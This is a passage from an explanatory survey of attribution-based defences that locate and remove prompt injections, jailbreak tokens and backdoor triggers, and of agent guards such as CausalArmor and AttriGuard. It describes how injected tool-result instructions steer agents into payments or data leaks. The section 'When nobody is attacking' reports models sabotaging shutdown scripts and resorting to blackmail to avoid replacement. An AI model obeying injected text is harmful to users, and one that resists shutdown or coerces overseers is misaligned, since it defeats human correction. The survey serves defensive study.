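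### How many runs each method needs

In one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, the documents averaged about 112 passages of 100 words each. Scoring one output for a document of that length would take roughly this many runs:

| Method | Runs for $n$ texts | Runs for 112 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Single-text contribution | $n$ | 112 |
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | 113 |
| ContextCite | Chosen in advance | 32 or more |
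| Shapley, exact | $2^n$ | $5 \times 10^{33}$ |
| Shapley, 20 random orders | $20n$ | 2,240 |

Single-text contribution gives the model one passage at a time, so it took about 4 seconds per output on these documents, compared with 192 seconds for leave-one-out. ContextCite can do all its runs at once on separate machines and use the same runs to score every sentence of a response.

Exact Shapley values can be computed only when there are few texts, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) also notes for retrieved documents. The usual shortcut is to sample random orders, but too few orders give unreliable scores. If five texts are redundant, only the first of them in each order gets credit. After five random orders, a given text has a 33% chance of never coming first, which would leave its score close to zero. After 20 orders, the chance is about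 1%.

### Small models as stand-ins

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses a set of shortcuts to reduce the computation leave-one-out needs. One is to reuse the model's earlier calculations for the text before the removed passage, such as the first 49 passages when the fiftieth is removed. In theory this halves the computation, and in practice it made scoring about 1.6 times faster.

Using a small model to score the large model's response saves more computation. The small model only has to calculate how likely that response is with each text missing. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, leave-one-out scores from Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 with those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

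Liu and colleagues also score whole paragraphs first, then score individual sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and the two had a correlation of 0.97. Combining the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster.

These correlations are strong, but Liu and colleagues measured them on question answering with ordinary documents and didn't test attacks. A small model may not respond to a planted instruction that controls a large one, or it may follow one that has no effect on the large model. A safer version of the shortcut uses the small model only to discard unlikely texts and scores the rest with the large model. The ten texts that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest included 85% of the texts with unusually high scores from the large model.

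Like leave-one-out, AttriBoT also has difficulty with redundant texts. If two copies of an instruction are in different paragraphs, removing either paragraph changes little, and the method may discard both. If they are in the same paragraph, that paragraph scores highly, but the sentences inside it again score close to zero. In the redundant example above, removing A and B together lowers the probability by 0.93, while their separate scores add up to only 0.05.

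### TracLLM's search

TracLLM also starts with groups, but it can use Shapley values to score them, which makes it much better at handling redundancy. The user chooses $K$, the number of texts to return. TracLLM splits the context in half repeatedly until there are more than $K$ groups. It scores each group as if it were a single text, keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups and splits each of those in half. It repeats these steps until every remaining group contains one text.

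With 112 passages and $K = 5$, TracLLM starts with eight groups of 14. It keeps five groups and splits them into ten groups of seven. After five rounds of scoring, it has five single passages. It scores at most 48 groups, so 20 random orders take about 960 runs instead of 2,240. The runs also get shorter because later rounds leave out the discarded passages. On stories averaging 18,409 words, TracLLM took 645 seconds per output, while computing Shapley values for every passage took 4,280 seconds.

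Wang and colleagues also change the Shapley calculation by averaging only the largest 20% of a group's contributions. Suppose again that any one of five texts is enough to produce the output. In 20 random orders, each text comes before the other four about 4 times, contributing 1 in those orders and 0 in the others, so its ordinary Shapley value is about 0.2. Averaging only its four largest contributions gives an expected value of about 0.83, rather than 1, because a text sometimes comes first in fewer than four orders. In one test with five planted documents, this change raised the share of returned texts that were malicious from 78% to 90%, though the gains were smaller in other tests.

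The drawback is that some of the highest values occur by chance. If an irrelevant text raises the probability by 0.3 in some orders and lowers it by 0.3 in equally many others, its ordinary average is zero, but its largest contributions average 0.3. The new scores also no longer add up to the total effect, so they are useful only for ranking.

TracLLM runs the whole search three times, once each with single-text contribution, leave-one-out and Shapley values. It doubles the leave-one-out scores, then gives each text the highest of its three scores, so that another method can still find a text that one method misses.

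### TracLLM's guarantee

Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, TracLLM will return every text responsible for an output. The proof covers two situations. In one, the model produces the output exactly when every text in some set $T^*$ is present. In the other, it produces the output exactly when at least one text in $T^*$ is present. The proof also assumes that

- $v$ is 1 if the model produces the output and 0 if it doesn't,
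- TracLLM uses exact Shapley values, and
- $K$ is at least as large as the number of texts in $T^*$.

A group with no text from $T^*$ never changes whether the output appears, so its Shapley value is zero. A group that contains such a text makes the difference in at least one order of adding the groups, so its Shapley value is positive. This happens when the group is added first if any one text is enough, or last if all the texts are necessary. At most $K$ groups can have a positive value, so TracLLM never discards any of them.

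Wang and colleagues infer that an attacker would struggle to plant texts that both work and escape detection. The theorem supports this only when its assumptions hold, and their experiments depart from them. TracLLM samples 20 orders instead of using all of them, and it uses probabilities instead of ones and zeros. In their main prompt injection tests, some injected instructions spanned two passages, so there were often more than five malicious passages when $K$ was 5.

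A mixture of the two situations can also cause the search to miss responsible texts. Suppose the output appears if texts A and B are both present or if text C is present. If A and C fall into the same group, that group produces the output without B. Adding B's group then makes no difference in any order, so it scores zero, just like a group of harmless text. TracLLM may discard B and then give A no credit, because A does nothing without B. Deleting C would leave A and B in the context, which together would still produce the output.

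Running TracLLM more than once may solve this. Wang and colleagues suggest deleting the $K$ texts it returns, checking whether the model still gives the output, and, if it does, repeating the search on the remaining text. When they injected ten malicious instructions into each document and kept $K$ at 5, the process stopped after 2.11 searches on average, and attack success fell from 79% to 1%.

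## Choosing what to do with the tokens found

After ranking the tokens, a defender has to decide what to change. Suppose the top-ranked text is a sentence in a hotel's confirmation email that tells an agent to forward the user's passport scan. The simplest edit is to delete the sentence. Deletion removes the whole instruction and works with any model, including one that the defender can reach only through a company's servers. But it also removes any useful information in the deleted text and may change the meaning of what remains.

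Masking replaces the text with a placeholder, so the other tokens keep their positions. It suits models trained with mask tokens, which most chat models were not. Refilling adds a step in which another model replaces the placeholder with plausible text. This keeps the sentence fluent but may introduce a claim that wasn't in the original. Rewriting, which CausalArmor applies to suspicious tool results, can keep useful details such as a booking reference and drop the injected instruction, but the rewriting model is exposed to the attack.

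A defender with access to the weights can change the tokens' vectors instead of the text. Token Highlighter's soft removal does this before the first layer, and other methods do it in the middle layers. These edits can be partial, so choosing the wrong tokens may do less damage.

None of this helps much when the responsible text is the developer's own instruction. The system still needs an instruction there, so the developer has to correct the wording.

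### Removing backdoor triggers

In 2023, two teams used attribution to choose edits for text classifiers with backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants, usually by tampering with the training data. For example, a classifier with a backdoor might label film reviews correctly unless a review contains a trigger, such as a nonsense word, in which case it gives the label the attacker wants. Researchers insert the triggers themselves, so they know which words a good method should find.

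*IMBERT* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared gradients with attention on BERT, an early transformer. The gradient version ranks tokens by gradient norm, using the model's predicted label as the target. The attention version ranks them by how much attention they receive in the last layer. When the triggers were nonsense words, 94% to 99% of the tokens that gradients ranked highest were triggers, compared with 36% to 61% for attention. When the trigger was a whole sentence, the gap was smaller, and attention did better on one of the three datasets.

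They then removed the top three tokens from each film review:

| Edit | Nonsense words: attack success | Accuracy on clean reviews | Sentence: attack success | Accuracy on clean reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.4% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Delete, by attention | 70.7% | 84.2% | 17.8% | 83.0% |
| Delete, by gradient | 36.7% | 75.8% | 14.0% | 75.7% |
| Mask, by gradient | 36.0% | 77.2% | 13.7% | 76.4% |
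| Delete, by gradient, with a threshold | 60.4% | 91.4% | 18.9% | 92.1% |

Deleting the tokens and masking them gave nearly the same results. Both made the classifier less accurate on clean reviews, because the highest-ranked tokens in a clean review are the ones needed to classify it correctly. For example, "a sometimes tedious film" no longer sounds like a complaint without "tedious".

The threshold in the last row relies on saturation. When the input contains a trigger, a backdoored model is so confident that all its gradients are small, while gradients on clean text vary widely. IMBERT therefore deletes a token only if its gradient norm is below 1. This restored nearly all the lost accuracy but let many more of the nonsense-word attacks through.

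So an almost perfect ranking still left 60% of those attacks working. Part of the problem is the number of deletions, since the attack inserts one, three or five nonsense words and IMBERT removes up to three tokens. He and colleagues blame reviews with fewer triggers than deletions, where the method also deletes words that carry the true meaning. Reviews with five triggers probably matter too, because two triggers remain after three deletions. If the three counts were equally common, this would affect a third of the attacked reviews, close to the 36.7% attack success rate without a threshold. When the researchers gave IMBERT the number of triggers in each review, attack success fell to 12.2% and accuracy stayed at 92.4%.

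Attribution did have a clear advantage over ONION, a defence that deletes words that make a text less fluent. ONION left 99.8% of the inserted-sentence attacks working, since an ordinary sentence doesn't look out of place. But neither method did much against a backdoor whose trigger is a sentence structure, because there is no particular word to delete. IMBERT lowered that attack's success rate on film reviews by only 1.4 percentage points, to 94.1%. He and colleagues add that the software used to restructure the sentences often garbled them, so some of the attack's apparent successes may be ordinary classification errors.

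Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, got strong protection from a much less accurate detector, AttDef. It divides the prediction's score among the words by passing it backwards through the network, then masks every word whose share exceeds a threshold. If the defender has the poisoned training data, AttDef also compiles a list of suspicious words from it and masks them wherever they appear. Only 16% of the words it detected were triggers, and it found 65% of the triggers. Attack success still fell by 80 percentage points on average, while the model's accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

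BFClass, an older method, found 47% of the triggers, and 44% of the words it flagged were triggers, but it lowered attack success by only 23 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute the large gap to what each method does with the words it suspects. AttDef masks all of them, whereas BFClass first checks whether removing them changes the prediction, and leaves many real triggers in place.

Masking too much does little harm when the task is to decide whether a review is positive. But if masking removed five harmless words for every malicious one from an agent's input, it could easily remove an account number.

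AttDef was weaker without the training data, lowering attack success by 48 points on average. On a set of offensive tweets, the reduction was only 24 points with three triggers in each tweet, but 61 points with one. Li and colleagues suspect that several triggers share the attribution, so fewer of them cross the threshold, much as planted texts share attention. AttDef edits an input only if a separate model first finds a word that looks out of place. Removing this check raised the average loss of accuracy from 1.7 to 3.2 points.

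Newer research has tested backdoors in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. *SoK* describes classifiers that use a model's internal signals to detect triggered prompts. It measures them by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. A perfect score is 1. Classifiers based on the effects of replacing tokens scored 0.56 to 0.91, while those based on the model's hidden vectors scored 0.92 to 0.99. The token-based classifiers received only summary statistics, such as the average effect, which leave out the trigger's location. Even so, hidden vectors seem better for a defender who only wants to block the prompt.

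### Replacing toxic words

Deleting the abusive words from a comment often leaves a broken sentence, so detoxification systems replace them. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) uses attribution to find the words that led a toxicity classifier to label a comment toxic, then changes the comment so that the classifier no longer does. The method needs no list of banned words, and in principle it can catch abuse that depends on context.

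However, the scores explain the classifier's output, not the writer's intent or readers' reactions. According to the paper, an inaccurate classifier gives unreliable explanations. Sarcasm is a particular problem for word replacement, because every word in a sarcastic insult may be polite.

The task has since moved towards having language models rewrite the entire comment. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) adds pairs of toxic and cleaned-up sentences in German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Amharic. It also analyses what makes sentences toxic in nine languages and uses the findings to guide the reasoning a model writes out before rewriting them. Attribution-like information still guides the rewrite, but the model can also change words that nobody flagged.

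### Pruning tokens in the middle layers

In *SafePTR*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) remove vectors instead of words, in models that take images as well as text as input. They first looked for the layers where jailbreaks take effect. Removing the vectors of the attacking image or text from just two to four consecutive early-middle layers cut attack success from 67.3% to 4.2%.

To decide which tokens to remove there, they compare each token's vector $h_i$ with the vector $r$ of a short instruction to answer safely:

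$$s_i = 1 - \cos(h_i, r)$$

The score is zero when the two vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. This is an odd attribution score because it measures how little a token resembles a safety instruction, not how much it affects the output. In two of the three models, between 0.56% and 0.93% of tokens exceeded the threshold, and in the third up to 1.66% did. The paper concludes that less than 1% of tokens in these layers induce the unsafe behaviour.

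But SafePTR itself prunes 10% of the tokens, and its results with other settings on LLaVA-1.5-7B suggest why. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench are collections of image-based jailbreaks, and MME tests ordinary image understanding.

| Share of tokens pruned | FigStep success | MM-SafetyBench success | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.0% | 52.3% | 1,504 |
| 2.5% | 39.4% | 43.6% | 1,511 |
| 5% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 1,524 |
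| 10% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1,538 |
| 40% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1,402 |

Pruning 2.5% of tokens removes about four times as many as the threshold flagged in this model, yet most of the attacks still worked, so the flagged tokens can't be the whole cause. Tokens with lower scores may carry the same harmful meaning, which would be redundancy again, or removing enough tokens of any kind in these layers may break the attack. Pruning random tokens would help distinguish these explanations, as it did for Token Highlighter, but the main ablations don't include that control.

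Pruning alone also made the model less useful, lowering its score on MM-Vet, another test of image understanding, from 30.3 to 24.5. SafePTR therefore runs an unpruned copy of the same two layers and uses it to fill the gaps before the later layers. With this step the score was 32.3, and attack success fell slightly further. The extra work increased the time for a LLaVA-1.5 response from 3.52 to 3.67 seconds. The gaps can't be filled this way when words are deleted from the prompt, because the words are then missing from every layer.

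### Re-scoring after every change

SafePTR ranks the tokens in a layer and prunes the chosen ones together. Kumar and Ahuja use LOCA to find the smallest set of internal changes that restores refusal. LOCA makes one change at a time and recomputes all the scores before choosing the next.

Each possible change adjusts one token's vector in one direction. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's vectors into components, many of which people can interpret. LOCA sets the chosen component to the value it had in the plain request that the model refused. With $h_i$ as the jailbreak's vector for token $i$, $h^o_i$ as the matching vector from the plain request and $v$ as the direction, the predicted effect is

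$$d(i, v) = \big(\nabla_{h_i} \mathrm{KL}^{\top} v\big)\,\big((h^o_i - h_i)^{\top} v\big)$$

Like gradient times input, this multiplies a slope by a distance, but the baseline is a real refused request instead of a vector of zeros. LOCA makes the change with the most negative value, which should bring the first output token closest to the refusal. On Llama, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.81.

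A small example shows why recomputing helps. Suppose a model will refuse once some measure of compliance falls by 7. On its own, change A would lower it by 5, B by 4.8 and C by 3. But A and B undo the same thing, so after A, B lowers it by only another 0.2. A method that ranks the changes once and makes two picks A and B, for a total of 5.2, and the jailbreak still works. A method that re-scores after A picks C instead, for a total of 8, and the model refuses.

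The experiments fit this account. Llama needed about six to eight changes in early layers, and the other models averaged about nine for Gemma-3-27B, ten for Qwen-3-8B and twelve for Gemma-2-2B. Two earlier methods, which average gradients over all the tokens and choose every change at once, generally failed even after 20 changes. On Gemma-2, Kumar and Ahuja also tested a version of LOCA that scores each token separately but ranks only once. The full method beat it on every measure, so re-scoring helps even when the scores are specific to each token. Twenty changes took the full method seven seconds, compared with less than two for the one-shot methods.

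Re-scoring can still miss some interactions between changes. If two changes do nothing separately but restore refusal together, both start with scores near zero and LOCA may never try either. Leave-one-out has the same problem with redundant texts. It's better to start by scoring groups, as TracLLM does.

LOCA is also harder to turn into a defence than its results might suggest. It needs the plain version of the request, and the changes it uses to restore refusal may not correspond to any text the user wrote. In one role-play jailbreak, two changes in a middle layer were enough to restore refusal. One of them was at a token of the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds every message, so deleting that token would make no sense.

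A control experiment also casts some doubt on the explanations. LOCA has to match tokens in the jailbreak with tokens in the plain request, and random matching worked about as well as more careful schemes. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most tokens of a refused request carry similar safety information. If so, some of the changes may work by importing a refusal from the plain request, regardless of what made the jailbreak succeed.

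### Tokens compared with neurons and layers

*SoK* compares interventions at several levels in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the token level, the researchers took successful jailbreaks and replaced each token in turn with padding. They counted a jailbreak as broken if any one replacement made the response safe. Success fell from 100% to between 24% and 30% for GCG's optimised strings, but only to between 64% and 72% for AutoDAN's fluent prompts. Replacing a single token can therefore break most GCG attacks, while the influence of a fluent attack is spread across its wording.

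These are best cases for a defender, because finding the right token meant trying every one and having GPT-4o judge each response. A longer prompt also allows more attempts, and some may succeed by luck.

The other interventions weakened the model's refusals instead. The researchers disabled parts of the model and measured how often it then answered harmful requests that it had refused. The rate rose from zero to between 91% and 93% when they removed runs of consecutive layers, and to between 47% and 58% when they switched off the neurons most associated with safety. Shifting the hidden vectors raised it to between 93% and 96%. These figures show that refusal depends heavily on a few layers, mostly early ones, and that damaging them is easy. They don't show that editing layers is a better defence than intervening on tokens, because repairing a model's response to one bad prompt is a different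 task, and removing a layer would affect every prompt.

The study's detection results are easier to compare because every signal was tested on the same task, separating jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. Neuron-based classifiers had F1 scores of at least 0.977 and took less than 0.15 seconds per prompt. Token-based ones scored between 0.43 and 0.88 and took three to four seconds. The ordinary prompts were harmless instructions, so a classifier could do well just by recognising dangerous topics. Still, if the only action is to refuse, reading the hidden vectors is faster and more accurate. A defender who wants to keep the rest of a long document needs to know where the bad text is, which these classifiers don't show.

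### When nobody is attacking

A model can also misbehave because of something its developer or user wrote in good faith. To find the cause, researchers ablate the prompt by hand, changing one part at a time.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. OpenAI's o3 sometimes did so even after being told to allow the shutdown.

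*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown. The team read the model's reasoning and found that it treated finishing the problems as its main goal and often mistook the shutdown notice for part of a puzzle. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting. The same wording also stopped o3 and o4-mini from resisting.

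Palisade Research had less success with its own rewording in *Shutdown resistance*, where the strongest version of the prompt gives shutdown priority over every other instruction. Clearer wording reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the shutdown script. The two results are hard to reconcile unless small differences in the wording or set-up have large effects. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, supports that reading. Resistance varied with the instruction's strength, clarity and position. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

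Even a correction that works every time doesn't prove that the original wording was the cause. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that a model might still treat shutdown as an obstacle to its goal but give more weight to an explicit order. Adding a strong new instruction can't rule this out. DeepMind's other test is more informative because it removed the conflict between the two instructions. The team asked the models to shut down only after finishing the task, and they complied every time. In this environment, the conflict seems necessary for the resistance.

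Removing the suspected cause from a prompt does not always remove the behaviour. A commenter quoted an Anthropic experiment in which models could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. Most of them still resorted to blackmail when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and told them that the replacement had the same goals.

One of the DeepMind researchers called the clearer instruction a "sticking plaster", and it probably would not prevent a different kind of misbehaviour. But correcting an instruction has a practical advantage over editing a live message, because the developer can test the new wording thousands of times before anyone uses it.

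### Deleting without attribution

A defender can also skip the ranking and try many deletions. *SoK* describes one such method, erase-and-check, which removes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. If the filter flags any shortened version, the defender blocks the whole prompt.

Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defender runs a filter on the full prompt and on the 20 versions with one to 20 tokens removed from the end. One of these 21 versions is the harmful request with nothing added, so the attack can get through only if the filter would have missed the plain request. Attribution scores offer no comparable guarantee, because they can be wrong about which tokens the attacker added.

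The guarantee covers only attacks that add text. If a jailbreak rewords the request, deleting tokens won't recover a plain version. An injected instruction to forward an email may look harmless to a safety filter even on its own. The number of checks also grows quickly if the added tokens could be anywhere, since removing up to three tokens from a 40-token prompt gives 10,700 shortened versions. More checks also mean more false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless texts would block about 10% of harmless prompts after 21 independent checks, though the real figure should be lower because the versions are so similar. Using attribution to choose which deletions to try first could save time, but the defender loses the guarantee by skipping the rest.

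## Using attribution to stop an agent's harmful action

Input attribution is better suited to tool-using agents than to chatbots. The software that runs an agent already keeps the user's request separate from each tool result. A tool call is also a short, clear target for attribution, and the software can hold it back while a guard checks it.

The guards below all assume that a transfer should depend on the user's request if it came from that request, and on a web page if it came from that page. They differ in which text they change to test this. MELON, a defence from 2025, hides the user's request, runs the agent again and flags a call as suspicious if it still appears. AttriGuard keeps the request and weakens the tool results. CausalArmor and AgentSentry vary both the request and the tool results.

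### CausalArmor

When an agent proposes a privileged action, Kim and colleagues compare the per-token leave-one-out score of the user's request, $\bar{\Delta}_U$, with that of each tool result $S$, $\bar{\Delta}_S$. CausalArmor flags a result if

$$\bar{\Delta}_S > \bar{\Delta}_U - \tau$$

The operator chooses the margin $\tau$, which is zero by default.

Suppose the agent proposes a call of 20 tokens with a log-probability of −2.0. Without the user's request, the log-probability is −2.4, so the request scores $0.4 / 20 = 0.02$ per token. Without one of the tool results, it is −14.0, so that result scores $12.0 / 20 = 0.60$. Removing the request lowers the call's probability from about 14% to 9%, while removing the tool result lowers it to less than one in a million, so CausalArmor flags the tool result.

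A second tool result that scores 0.01 would pass at the default setting, but a margin of 0.05 would flag it too, because 0.01 is greater than $0.02 - 0.05$. A very large margin flags everything. A low score for the request isn't enough to raise an alarm, since a confused agent may propose an action that has little to do with either the request or the tool results.

After flagging a result, CausalArmor makes three changes:

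- A language model rewrites the flagged result. It sees the user's request and the name of the tool, and its instructions are to remove any commands and keep the relevant facts.
- A placeholder replaces everything the agent wrote after the first flagged result, including its reasoning.
- The agent chooses its action again from the edited context.

CausalArmor then executes the new action without scoring it. If the rewriting model misses the injected instruction and the agent follows it again, CausalArmor does not stop the second attempt.

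One of Kim and colleagues' examples shows why the agent's reasoning must be erased. A user asks an agent to act on a landlord's notice of a rent increase, and the notice contains a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. By the time the defence cleans the notice, the agent has already written that it needs to make this payment. The agent sends the money if that reasoning is left in place, but looks up the scheduled rent payment if it is erased. Averaged over all models and attacks, attack success was 0.29% with erasure and 1.75% without it. Benign utility was slightly higher with erasure, at 75.11% against 74.61%.

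Most commercial models don't reveal the probabilities needed to compute these scores, so a smaller stand-in model, usually Gemma-3-12B, computes them instead. This relies on small and large models giving similar leave-one-out scores, as AttriBoT found on ordinary documents. Kim and colleagues tested different stand-ins by measuring how many attacks on Gemini-3-Pro succeeded. Stand-ins with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. The Gemma models, which come from the same company as Gemini, balanced speed and protection better than the Qwen and Ministral models.

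On AgentDojo, attack success with the defence was at most 0.62% across three agents and three attack wordings, compared with 2% to 32% without it. Ordinary tasks took 1.22 to 1.30 times as long. Benign utility fell for the two stronger agents, from 92.78% to 86.60% for Gemini-3-Pro and from 89.44% to 82.47% for Claude 4 Sonnet. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to clean every tool result, lowered utility further, to 77.32% and 74.23%, so cleaning only the flagged results seems to preserve more of it.

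In DoomArena, a harder test, the attacker is a language model that reads the conversation and edits the shop database the agent relies on. With Gemini-3-Pro as the agent, CausalArmor cut attack success from 88.87% to 3.65%, while benign utility fell from 73.57% to 70.96%. PiGuard, a trained classifier, cut attack success to 5.57% but lowered benign utility to 55.13%. The attacker tailors its text to the conversation, but Kim and colleagues describe no search for text that would escape the attribution test. They warn that an attacker could try to spread an instruction over several tool results. In the multi-step attacks they examined, one piece of text still had to trigger the action, and that piece scored highly, but redundant instructions would still be a problem for leave-one-out.

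### CausalArmor's risk bound

Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability of a successful attack. Let $Y^*$ be the action the user wants, $Y$ a malicious action, $C'$ the context after cleaning and $S'$ the rewritten tool results. The proof makes two assumptions. With the rewritten results removed entirely, the agent must prefer the user's action by at least $\beta$:

$$\log P(Y^* \mid C' \setminus S') - \log P(Y \mid C' \setminus S') \ge \beta$$

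The rewritten results must also support the user's action more than the malicious one, by at least $\gamma$:

$$\Delta_{S'}(Y^*) - \Delta_{S'}(Y) \ge \gamma$$

Adding the two inequalities gives the agent's total preference for the user's action when the rewritten results are present. The probability of any one malicious action is then at most $e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}$. If there are $M$ malicious actions and the task takes $T$ steps, adding up the chances gives

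$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T M e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}$$

With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and $\beta + \gamma = 10$, the bound is 0.23%. With $\beta + \gamma = 3$, it is 249%, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 100%. The bound's usefulness therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are large.

That evidence is indirect. For $\beta$, Kim and colleagues point to the agents' success on ordinary tasks. But $\beta$ is the smallest gap over every step and every malicious action, and a high average success rate is weak evidence about the smallest gap. For $\gamma$, they show that rewriting sharply reduces the influence of the injected text and makes the user's request dominant again. This suggests that the rewriting works, but it doesn't measure $\gamma$.

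The assumptions also leave out the attacks that CausalArmor fails to detect. If it doesn't flag an injected instruction, the instruction is still in the context for the proof's comparison of the two actions. The agent may well prefer the malicious one, which makes $\beta$ negative. The bound mainly describes what happens after a correct attribution and a good rewrite, so it can't show that the attribution is reliable.

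### When an honest tool supplies the details

CausalArmor's default rule can also flag ordinary tool use. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent looks it up, so the transfer depends heavily on the search result. Nothing is wrong, because the user chose Alice and the tool only supplied her account number.

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They built 24 pairs of cases. The agent took exactly the same authorised action in both cases of a pair, but a necessary detail came from the user in one and from a legitimate tool in the other. No code had been released for the part of CausalArmor they were studying, so they rebuilt its scores from the published description.

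Moving the detail from the user to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs, whether a Llama or a Gemma model computed the scores. At CausalArmor's default margin, the verdict changed from "allow" to "flag" in 20 pairs with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

Ahad and colleagues then changed the action to an unauthorised one, such as a transfer to someone else. On average this looked more suspicious than the authorised action, so the scores do contain information about attacks. But with Llama, this change moved the gap between the user's score and the tools' score by only 0.53, compared with 1.18 for the harmless change of source. No threshold separated the two kinds of action well. Settings that flagged none of the authorised actions caught only 25% of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

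A false alarm does less damage in CausalArmor than in a guard that blocks the action. The rewriting model should keep Alice's account number, so the agent can propose the same transfer again. The user loses some time, and the rewriting model occasionally removes a detail by mistake. This may be why CausalArmor's benign utility falls by only a few points.

### AttriGuard

AttriGuard, which He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, introduced in March 2026, tries to allow for honest tools by weakening the tool results instead of removing them. The weakened text should still contain Alice's account number but have less power to give the agent orders. Let $p(c)$ be the probability that the agent proposes call $c$, and $p_0(c)$ the same probability when the tool results supply only information. He and colleagues would ideally measure

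$$\text{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p_0(c)$$

AttriGuard's test resembles a leave-one-out score, except that it weakens part of the input instead of removing it. But AttriGuard is designed for models that expose only their output, so it runs the agent once more and checks whether the tool call appears again.

A language model rewrites the tool results to weaken them, and the operator can choose the level of rewriting, which is 2 by default. Level 1 turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences. Level 2 also turns instructions into descriptions, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent". Level 3 also removes claims that one step is necessary for another.

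AttriGuard then has the agent choose its next calls again, using a copy of its history that keeps the user request and past actions but contains the weakened tool results. The past actions are kept fixed because an agent that started from the beginning might search for hotels before flights, and its later calls would then differ for reasons unrelated to an attack.

Each original call then goes through a survival check:

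- If the replay contains no call to the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call.
- If the replay contains the same call with the same details, AttriGuard allows it.
- If the tool matches but the details differ, a language model decides whether the original call is still consistent with the user's task.

After a block, the agent receives an empty result and a warning to concentrate on the user's request.

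The weakened text is only for checking calls. A call that passes the check runs in its original form, with details taken from the full tool results. When He and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini work directly from the weakened text, no attacks succeeded, but benign utility was 61.76%, compared with 70.59% for the normal version.

None of the four fixed attacks that He and colleagues tried on AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard on Gemini-2.5 Flash or Llama3.3-70B. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on average 16.89% of the time on Gemini and 15.48% on Llama. CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before it reads any outside text, also stopped every attack, but on Gemini it completed only 38.04% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.39% for AttriGuard. AttriGuard's success depended on the strength of the rewriting. With GPT-4.1-mini, attacks succeeded 12.17% of the time at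 level 1 and never at levels 2 and 3.

AttriGuard did less well on Agent Security Bench, where the success rate of one attack on GPT-4.1-mini fell only from 94.25% to 38.50%. He and colleagues explain that this benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user asked for it. AttriGuard is supposed to allow calls that the user requested.

Ahad and colleagues found a weakness in the survival check itself. They tested AttriGuard on authorised and unauthorised calls in contexts where outside text conflicted with the user's request. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised calls and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The language model that reviews partial matches blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it received and 66% of the authorised ones. But more than half of the unauthorised calls never reached it, because the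 replay had produced exactly the same call. Ahad and colleagues couldn't establish whether the conflicting text had still influenced those replays.

AttriGuard looked better when agents continued to the end of a task. In 70 runs with conflicting text, the unauthorised outcome occurred 24.3% of the time without the defence and 2.9% with it. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised calls, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user wanted. But it also blocked nine authorised calls, and the user did not get the intended result in any of those cases.

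In the version Ahad and colleagues tested, a block could also cause the next group of calls to skip the check, and 18 of 168 privileged calls ran unchecked. They reported the fault, and a small patch fixed it in their tests.

### How unstable replays block legitimate calls

AttriGuard assumes that a legitimate call will appear again in the replay. But a language model doesn't always make the same call twice, and He and colleagues saw some variation between runs even with their models set to be as repeatable as possible. The rewriting is another source of variation, because it may remove a useful detail or change which step seems most natural next.

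AttriGuard lowered benign utility most for Llama3.3-70B on AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls. The drop was about 20 percentage points. He et al. explain that Llama3.3-70B is less stable over long sequences than the commercial models they tested, so its replay more often differed from the original run even without an attack. AttriGuard can't tell these differences from those caused by weakening an injected instruction, so it blocks the call in both cases.

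Small error rates add up over a long task. If each legitimate call has a 2% chance of failing the check, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is 6% for a task with three calls and 30% for a task with 18.

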